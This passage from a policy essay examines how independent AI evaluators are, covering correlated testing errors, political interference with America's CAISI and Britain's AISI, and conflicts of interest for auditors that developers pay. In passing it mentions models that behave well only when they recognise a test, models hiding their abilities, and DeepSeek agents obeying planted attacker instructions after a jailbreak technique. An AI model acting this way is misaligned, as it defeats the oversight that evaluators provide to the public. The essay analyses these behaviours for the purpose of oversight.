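If m evaluators had unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the n evaluators are worth:

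m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With five evaluators and a correlation of 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation | 2 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 10 evaluators | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten countries besides Britain. If the errors of all 11 institutes had a correlation of 0.6 with one another, together they would provide less information than two evaluators whose errors were independent.

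The 0.6 is only an illustration, as there appears to be no published estimate for AI evaluators. The formula also treats all evaluators as equally accurate and every pair as equally alike, and it leaves out any bias that they all share. Leaving out shared bias is the most worrying simplification, because if a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, every evaluator may underestimate the danger. Averaging their results wouldn't correct that error, so even 1.5 would be too high.

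Averaging is also the wrong way to think about a search for flaws, in which one success is enough. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 40% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they work independently, all five will miss it only about 1% of the time. Now suppose that in 60% of cases they all rely on the same test, so they succeed or fail together, and in the rest they work independently. The correlation is again 0.6, and the probability that they all miss the flaw is

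0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.24.

The shared test has made a collective failure about 24 times as likely, although no individual evaluator has become any worse.

### When evaluators disagree

Frequent disagreement between evaluators would suggest that they form their judgments independently, but there are few public cases to study. AISI and CAISI, for example, assessed Kimi K3 together and published a single conclusion, although separate tests could have produced two.

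The clearest dispute is between AISI and a developer, Anthropic, over why newer Claude models behaved better in tests. Developers have credited AISI with finding more flaws than CAISI, but that may reflect AISI's larger budget and is weak evidence about whether the two institutes share assumptions.

Even a clear disagreement between evaluators may only reflect differences in how they ran their tests. In summer 2026 AISI reported that raising the limit on how much computing an agent could use changed its measured abilities, and even how fast AI seemed to be progressing. Paskov and colleagues cite similar effects from the wording of questions. Two evaluators with identical assumptions could therefore reach different results because one allowed more computing. If both set the limit too low, they would agree on a figure that was too low.

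### Which risks deserve a test?

Evaluators also share a view of what is worth testing. Critics complain that their common concern with catastrophe draws attention away from harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Developers might welcome that emphasis, since a warning about future weapons hurts current sales less than a finding that a chatbot treats some customers unfairly. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

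AISI's blog partly supports the critics. Of the 41 posts it listed between January and late October 2026, at least ten were about cyberattacks. About five were mainly about everyday harms or social effects: fraud, synthetic voices, flattery by chatbots, whether AI systems admit to being AI, and productivity at work. In late 2025, AISI had also published work on voters, political persuasion and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Blog posts are a crude measure of effort, but these subjects clearly get less attention than cyberattacks.

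AISI's defenders can reply that it should concentrate on what only a state can test. A university can check a public chatbot for racial bias, but it can't easily find out whether an unreleased model can provide secret information about making a weapon. The testers would need security clearance, and the results might be too dangerous to publish.

This is a good argument for AISI testing whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, but it doesn't justify everything AISI does. METR and private security companies also test AI agents and cyber abilities. Some tests that need a state aren't about catastrophes. For example, the law generally forbids private researchers to produce sexual images of children, so they can't freely test whether a model will make them.

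The critics' case is stronger against evaluators as a group than against AISI. A country with one small institute can reasonably put weapons first. But if 11 institutes all do so, the last few will add little to what the others know about weapons, and possibly none will look at other harms.

### Making evaluators less alike

Five evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent opinions. Cutting the correlation to 0.2 would raise that to 2.8, while adding more evaluators with the correlation still at 0.6 could never raise it above 1.7. A government that wants better advice should therefore hire different kinds of people before it funds another similar institute.

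Kwak suggests recruiting regulators from a wider range of backgrounds. An AI evaluator could employ accident investigators, epidemiologists and fraud detectives, who have seen other systems fail and whose status depends less on the AI industry. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for federally funded research centres, such as one run by MITRE, to assess American evaluation standards. These centres know defence better than most AI researchers, but they also depend on the government for work.

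Kwak also proposes official devil's advocates, who would argue against an agency's usual view. They would need some power to demand an answer. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned a Federal Reserve conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Prominent policymakers criticised him, and the Fed did not change its policy. An evaluator could require its director to reply in writing to a devil's advocate before publishing a reassuring result.

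Evaluators could write more of their tests without developers. Wagner wants officials to have a chance to draft rules before interest groups get involved, and the same order would suit test design. Testers could decide what counts as dangerous, write the test, and only then ask the developer to point out technical mistakes. They would lose some useful early advice but start from their own idea of the danger.

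Replication would also help, if evaluators did more than rerun each other's code. A rerun can catch a calculation error, but it repeats any mistaken assumption in the test. A second team that received only the question and wrote its own test could catch both. AISI estimated in summer 2026 that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability. That estimate would be a good one to replicate first, because anyone can download the two models without a developer's permission.

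Evaluators could also measure how similar their errors are. In 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game that compared ten ways to catch models deliberately hiding their abilities. A neutral organiser could run a similar exercise across institutes by planting known flaws in several models and recording which flaws each institute missed. The results would replace the assumed 0.6 with a measured figure.

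This duplication costs money, and common tools may make each evaluator more accurate. Suppose that sharing everything raises the correlation among five evaluators' errors from 0.2 to 0.6. Their combined estimate improves only if sharing also cuts each evaluator's error variance by almost half. Inspect might reduce errors that much for a new institute that would otherwise have to build its own software. A ready-made set of questions is less likely to do so for an experienced institute, which could keep Inspect and write its own tests.

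## Control of the evaluator by politicians

Evaluators with different staff and methods can still give the public the same one-sided picture if politicians decide what they publish. A minister may have as much reason as a developer to want a finding changed, and has more ways to get it changed.

A minister who has promised that AI will bring growth will not welcome a report that a popular model is unsafe. A minister who wants new powers, or wants voters to distrust a foreign rival, may prefer the danger to sound worse than it is. Politicians can therefore push an evaluator to understate or exaggerate risks, while developers mostly push it to stay silent about their own models. The direction of political pressure can also change after an election.

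Politicians can also reward officials more cheaply than developers can. In the example based on Laffont and Tirole's model, a developer had to spend £100m to offer an inspector something worth £1m. A minister can legally offer a promotion, a larger budget or a place in important meetings, and can later take them away. If such favours are worth half their cost to the official, taxpayers spend only £2m on a favour worth £1m.

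### Procedures, and agencies that opponents help to design

In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast asked how politicians control agencies that know more than the politicians do. Hearings and budget cuts take time and usually come after the damage is done. In a 1989 article, the same scholars explained that passing a new law may be impossible.

Suppose Congress wants an evaluator to publish 80% of its assessments, the president wants 20%, and they agree on a law that both expect to produce 50%. If the evaluator then publishes only 25%, Congress can't restore the bargain, because the president will veto the bill and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. If it publishes 75%, Congress will refuse the president's request to cut it back. New legislation won't correct any share between 20% and 80%, so whoever controls the evaluator day to day can choose any share in that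 range.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that politicians control agencies by fixing their procedures at the start. A law can specify whom an agency must consult, what it must disclose and how long it must wait before acting. Groups that the politicians care about then hear of a decision in time to complain. Procedures can also favour one side by placing the burden of proof on the other. An American drug company must prove that its medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but under a 1976 law the government had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. As a result, officials with identical views would restrict far more drugs than chemicals.

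CAISI had almost no procedures of this kind, because no statute created it. No law required it to publish any of its assessments, so the White House could withhold all of them without telling Congress.

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argues that an American law usually needs some support from people who dislike it. Opponents who can't stop a new agency will trade their votes for features that make it slow or weak, such as extra appeals, divided authority or a small staff. The 1970 law on workplace safety, for example, gave enforcement to the Labor Department, research to an institute in another department and appeals to a separate commission. An agency's supporters also tie it down with detailed rules, because they fear that opponents will run it after the next election.

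Moe's theory fits CAISI only partly, since presidents set it up alone, without having to bargain. It may fit better if Congress passes one of the bills to protect the center. His earlier work on the presidency is more useful. He argued there that voters hold presidents responsible for nearly everything the government does, so presidents try to control agencies by appointing loyal people and moving decisions into the White House. An agency without a statute has little protection against either.

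### Direction and interference

Voters elect politicians to direct public bodies, so an evaluator that ignored them would also be a problem. A minister can properly decide which dangers AISI studies, how much it spends and what the government does about the results. Changing a result, or punishing the person who found it, is interference. Less clear cases can be judged by whether the politician would have given the same order whatever the tests had shown. By this standard, a minister can tell AISI before testing begins to study cyberattacks instead of bias, but cannot ask it to rewrite the conclusion of a finished report.

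Orders to keep results secret are harder to judge. Suppose 30% of models have a serious flaw. If politicians published every reassuring report and hid every worrying one, the public could infer that any model without a report had a serious flaw. If security concerns also kept half of the reassuring reports secret, a model without a report would have a 46% chance of a serious flaw (0.3 divided by 0.3 + 0.35). If politicians banned all reports, the public's estimate would stay at 30%.

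A complete ban hides bad news best, but an official worried only about leaks might also order one. Exceptions to a ban reveal more about politicians' motives, because they show which results politicians are happy for people to see.

### The new mission and the DeepSeek evaluation

The Trump administration openly changed the American center's name and mission in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it would also act as the industry's main contact in government and help guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

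This direction was legitimate because the administration announced it publicly, before the tests it would affect, and voters could object. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, even welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). However, CAISI's work testing models can conflict with its work opposing foreign regulation. If it found that an American model was dangerous, it would give foreign governments an argument for the regulation it was supposed to oppose.

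A finding about a Chinese company raises no such conflict. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

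Lutnick's statement in the same release went further than these results. He said "American AI dominates" and that the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The center had tested one foreign company, so it had no evidence about French or Canadian models. The claim that DeepSeek cost more was based on a comparison with a single American model, which was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* noted that the tests left out DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2, though the company had released it only the day before.

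The gaps in security are large enough that even a fairly sceptical reader could believe them, and there is no sign that Lutnick changed any of the results. But he controlled how they were presented, and many people would have read only his summary. His staff had also chosen a question whose likely answer suited him, since the administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

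CAISI's later work on Chinese models was less flattering to the United States. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's general abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and its cyber abilities as similar to those of an Anthropic model only four months older. It also found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than other open-weight Chinese models. CAISI would probably have omitted that finding if it existed to produce propaganda.

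### From the removal of Burns to the June order

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official confirmed the department had "decided to move in a different direction".

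Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) reports that anonymous sources told The Washington Post that Burns had started on Monday and that the White House had pushed him out on Thursday because he had worked at Anthropic. Their explanation is plausible because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. A president may choose a director he trusts, but removing one for this reason would lead other experts to conclude that working for a company the administration opposes could end a government career.

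On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department soon removed the details from its website without explanation. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the White House had ordered the removal while it finished an executive order on AI. The story also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The removal didn't cancel the agreements, and CAISI kept testing.

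President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. CAISI, which already did similar work, was not one of the three.

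A week later, another report based on anonymous sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The administration did not deny it, and a Republican senator took it seriously enough to write to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He accepted the need to protect secrets, but argued that publishing findings helped other researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

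The halt was not complete, and the exceptions suited the administration. CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, GLM-5.2 on 17 July and Kimi K3, jointly with AISI, later that month. As of early December 2026, NIST listed no recent assessment of an American model, although the center's predecessor had published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, under President Biden.

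Khanna (2026), writing as the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The published summary for GLM-5.2 contains no findings on either. An administration that only wanted to embarrass China would have kept such findings in, and nobody has explained their absence.

### Decisions without the evaluator

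CAISI had little influence over the government's largest interventions that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. Five senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, described these events in a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026).

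CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the evaluation had little effect. Senior figures such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles decided the matter, and business leaders also tried to influence it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, whose department does not oversee AI testing. Meanwhile, Fall held technical meetings.

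Anthropic later claimed that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). CAISI may well have agreed, but it wasn't publishing its own assessments of American models. Because of the ban, which was a political order, the public had to learn the evaluator's opinion from the company it had evaluated, which is one of the results that people fear from capture.

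Fall left in July after about three months. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed his departure to MeriTalk, but no public account gives his reasons. Khanna asked in his letter why the White House had "ousted" both directors, but elsewhere in the letter he wrote that Fall resigned, which matches the news reports. Fall's departure is therefore weaker evidence of political control than Burns's removal.

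Khanna also asked why the testing agreements had disappeared and why CAISI couldn't publish. The five senators wanted to know which officials decided whether a model was too dangerous, and what part CAISI played. In 1984, McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared this kind of oversight to a fire alarm, since legislators wait for someone affected to complain instead of monitoring every agency themselves. Such oversight works badly when an agency's work is secret. In this case, journalists raised the alarm after unnamed officials talked to them.

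### The Super Intelligence Force and the November report

On 29 September Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in most official documents. By the next day, NIST's 2017 page *Super intelligence* used the new term. CAISI became CAISSI that autumn. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". We can therefore infer little from the new name about the center's independence, except that the president can choose its vocabulary.

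A few days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. None of them is from the Commerce Department.

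The group reports to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the government, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Trump had just obtained a voluntary safety accord from developers but had also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An official writing for the group would therefore know which conclusion the president preferred.

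In November two former officials with knowledge of the discussions told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News, does not name the office, which could be the Super Intelligence Force or another office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. The former officials said the conversations were continuing, but they did not claim that anyone had changed a test result.

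The informality is itself a problem because the Commerce Department remains responsible for CAISI on paper while someone else may be giving the instructions. If Trump had moved CAISI into the White House by public order, Congress would know whom to question about a missing report.

Cairncross also lost his job in November. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, will replace him, according to The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time*. By early December CAISSI was publishing guidance again. It had issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and was taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks. Guidance on how to test a model is useful, but it is less likely to embarrass anyone than a test result is.

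### Four explanations

Industry influence, rivalry between agencies, hostility to Anthropic and security secrecy each explain some of this. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each explanation fits.

| Event | Industry influence | Agency rivalry | Hostility to Anthropic | Security secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of Burns | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Withdrawal of the May announcement | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair |
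| Halt to reports on American models | Fair | Good | Poor | Good |
| CAISI's small part in the June decisions | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Continued reports on Chinese models | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |

OpenAI supported CAISI, whereas a simple account of regulatory capture predicts that developers would welcome the silencing of their evaluator. The company spoke to officials about preserving CAISI's power, and in June it published a policy blueprint that called for giving the center more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised CAISI's testing to reporters. The people who reportedly silenced CAISI wanted evaluations to give more weight to security, while David Sacks, an investor close to the industry, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow AI down.

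OpenAI's support may be self-interested. CAISI is a civilian body whose mission includes helping the industry, and it can't block a release. A company that expects some government testing might reasonably prefer CAISI to the NSA, whose officials could decide that a model was too risky to release on time. Amazon's access to Bessent shows that companies had influence in June, but their aims differed, and there is no sign that they wanted CAISI silenced.

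Rivalry between officials fits more of the events than any other explanation. Some officials reportedly resented Cairncross because they thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. But the rivalries shifted quickly. The Wall Street Journal described the order as a victory for both Cairncross and Bessent, and nine days later Axios reported a deepening clash between them. Lutnick gained influence that month, yet CAISI, which is part of his department, still couldn't publish normally. The evidence also comes from unnamed officials, who may have talked to reporters to help their own side.

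Hostility to Anthropic is the best explanation for Burns's removal and may have made officials more willing to restrict the company's models. But it can't explain the withdrawal of an announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also didn't determine everything the administration did, since the NSA was reportedly using an Anthropic model in April.

Officials had a real reason for secrecy, since a detailed report on how an American model finds flaws in computer networks could help an attacker. The June order made the new measurements classified, but CAISI's May agreements already allowed testing in classified settings, so secrecy alone did not require another group. CAISI could also have published an American model's overall scores and left out anything that would help an attacker. Officials had less reason to protect a Chinese company's secrets, which explains some of the difference in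 treatment, but they would have made the same distinction if they simply wanted good news about American AI.

The June order probably came from a mixture of secrecy and rivalry, and the April dismissal from hostility to Anthropic. If CAISI starts publishing assessments of American models under Cairncross's successor, that will be some evidence that his personal part in the dispute mattered. If it still publishes none, a settled policy is the more likely cause.

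### Whether closeness helps

Some people welcome the center's move towards the White House and told the Associated Press that it could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The summer's events support the point about prominence, because CAISI had tested the right model at the right time when it was further from the White House, and this changed very little.

Suppose an evaluator at a distance from politicians reports 90 of every 100 dangers it finds, but the government acts on only a tenth of its reports, so it prevents harm from nine. An evaluator in the White House might report only 50 for fear of upsetting the president, but persuade the government to act on 60% of them, preventing harm from 30. On these figures, the evaluator does more good in the White House, even though it withholds half the dangers it finds. The calculation changes if outsiders also rely on the evaluator,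 because businesses may take its silence about the other 50 as reassurance.

The defence is weaker on funding so far, because the center's allocation was still $10m a year, according to the same November story. Regular contact with the president's staff also doesn't require giving them control over publication. CAISI could brief them first and later publish a version safe for public release, on a fixed schedule.

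An evaluator can be close to a head of government and still publish awkward findings, as AISI has done. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she gave up the two posts, the Cabinet Office quoted the AI minister's praise for her part in an AI deal with Ukraine and in creating AI Growth Zones, areas that the government has chosen for AI infrastructure. So one of the people responsible for finding faults in AI was also helping the government to promote it. AISI still reported dangerous behaviour by American companies' models and mistakes in its own tests.

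Leung's double role was public, so readers could take it into account, and AISI kept publishing. Those differences seem to matter more than physical or political distance from the prime minister. But AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI. Ministers changed its name and focus in 2025 and moved it to another department in 2026, both without a new law. Moe thought a British government, with a majority in Parliament, had less need than an American one to compromise with opponents, but that its successor could undo its work just as easily.

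AISI has also had an easier political test, because Andy Burnham wants other countries to take the dangers of AI seriously and the institute's warnings help him. A report criticising a system his government was installing across the civil service would be a much harder test of AISI's independence, especially if it was ready a week before an election.

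## Auditors paid by developers, and competition between evaluators

Some people would rather have private firms and nonprofits test AI models than have a government body do it, because private auditors don't have to please a minister or worry about elections. But if the developer pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up four layers of checks. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board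 then receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force. It names no auditors, sets no detailed standards for their tests, assigns no agency to supervise them and contains no penalties, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Trump called it "morally binding" but told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no deadlines until the companies met Trump's Super Intelligence Force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day,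 according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one just by signing a contract.

Each company hires its own auditor, and so normally chooses and pays it. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require the company to show the report to CAISSI, Congress or the public. Directors may learn a lot from such an audit about whether their company's controls work, but a minister or customer may learn nothing.

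Anthropic made a similar arrangement at about the same time, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training and question staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. AISI's researchers reportedly get far less access.

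But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would remove part of the conflict of interest.

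### An experiment with auditors' pay

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, which visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator.

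The system had several rules to keep auditors honest. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Even so, by 2009 the auditors, the plants and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describe a market in which auditors lost money if they did the work properly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors probably never took all the measurements. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business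 because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 233 of 473 plants, while the other 240 kept the old one. Auditors were assigned to the 233 plants at random and paid from a common fund. A second team repeated 20% of the auditors' visits, typically about six days later. The auditors knew this could happen but not when. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more.

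| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average, from the plant | 45,000 rupees from a common fund; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Repeat checks that auditors faced | None | 20% of visits |
| Pollution falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73%, when the true share was 19% | 39%, when the true share was 14% |

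Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. The true figure was 59%, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network that several of the economists belong to. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them by lottery, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

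The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

Another part of the experiment suggests that more government testing may not be enough. The researchers hired retired officials to raise the number of state inspections at some plants from about two a year to four. In the preliminary results, the regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that plants ignored the extra visits because several steps still separated an inspection from any punishment.

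The new audit system changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. For example, the fee nearly doubled, and the extra money alone might have paid for more careful work. According to 3ie (2019), which funds such studies, the results convinced the regulator to approve random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012, but it did not put them into effect until January 2015.

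### What keeps a paid auditor honest

Suppose an auditor expects to make a profit of A by keeping a client, and S by selling the same client other services. An honest but damaging report loses the client with probability q. A falsely reassuring report gets the auditor caught with probability b, at a cost of L. Honesty pays if

bL > q(A + S).

Suppose an auditor makes £1m in profit from auditing a client. It has a 30% chance of losing the client if it publishes a damaging report, and a 20% chance of getting caught if it publishes a false one. To deter a false report, the penalty has to be above £1.5m. If the auditor also makes £10m from other work for the client, the penalty has to be above £16.5m. This increase supports the open letter's rule against outside business.

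Gujarat's lottery and common fund brought q close to zero because a plant could no longer drop its auditor, and the repeat checks raised b. Under the accord, by contrast, developers choose their auditors and can replace them, and nobody has to repeat an auditor's tests.

Repeat checks would also be harder to run on AI models than on chimneys. In Gujarat, a second team could use the same equipment a week later and expect a similar reading. Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). If two AI auditors disagreed, the lenient one could often attribute the disagreement to differences in test settings.

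The accord also lacks Gujarat's penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator there had cut off water or power to almost 10% of plants, at least temporarily. A developer faces no such threat when an honest auditor reports to a board committee, although directors might fear lawsuits if they ignored a written warning.

### Credit ratings

Bond investors used to pay for credit ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) didn't do so for corporate bonds until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's on average. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was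 mainly on bonds where S&P had more to gain, such as those that would bring in larger fees.

The whole rating agency gains from a generous rating in this conflict, whereas the other conflict involves individual analysts who want a job with a company they rate. This conflict did the most damage in the market for securities built from mortgages and other loans before the 2008 financial crisis. A few investment banks brought most of the deals, and they could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most favourable one. In a 2012 study, John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 of these deals and found that a leading agency had often given the top rating to a larger share of a deal than its own model supported.

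More competition made corporate credit ratings worse. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the rise of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained business, Moody's and S&P issued higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

Competition can also raise standards. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips showed in 2012 that when S&P began rating American insurers, it set stricter requirements for a comparable rating than A.M. Best, the agency that had dominated the market. Strong insurers were willing to pay for S&P's rating because it distinguished them from weaker ones. An AI developer that believed its models were the safest might hire a strict auditor for the same reason, but its less careful rivals would not.

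Han Xia's 2014 study of Egan-Jones, a small rating agency that investors paid, is the most useful for AI. When Egan-Jones began covering a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more informative. Issuers still paid S&P, but investors could now compare its ratings with those of an agency that issuers didn't pay. AISI could have the same effect on private auditors if it tested some of the same models and published its results.

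### Boeing staff working for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing pays them and manages their careers. US airlines had an excellent safety record under this system in the decade before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

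Faulty readings from a sensor had triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that pushed the nose of the aircraft down. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. The assumption in federal guidance was that pilots would respond in four seconds. Several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency.

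The committee also obtained an internal survey from 2016, when Boeing was seeking approval for the aircraft. Of the employees surveyed, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA had fewer than 50 people to oversee about 1,500 of these Boeing representatives, so it was unlikely to notice what they left out.

Unlike a rating agency, which still has other clients after offending one, a Boeing engineer has a single employer. So do the internal teams that developers promised in the accord, and they lack the kind of formal duty to a regulator that Boeing's representatives had to the FAA. Embedded evaluators are somewhat safer because they work for another firm, though they may spend months among the developer's staff.

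Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more say over which company employees could represent the agency and by banning companies from interfering with them. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The agency can then compare what each side finds, much as the second teams' checks allowed in Gujarat.

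### Three plans for licensed private overseers

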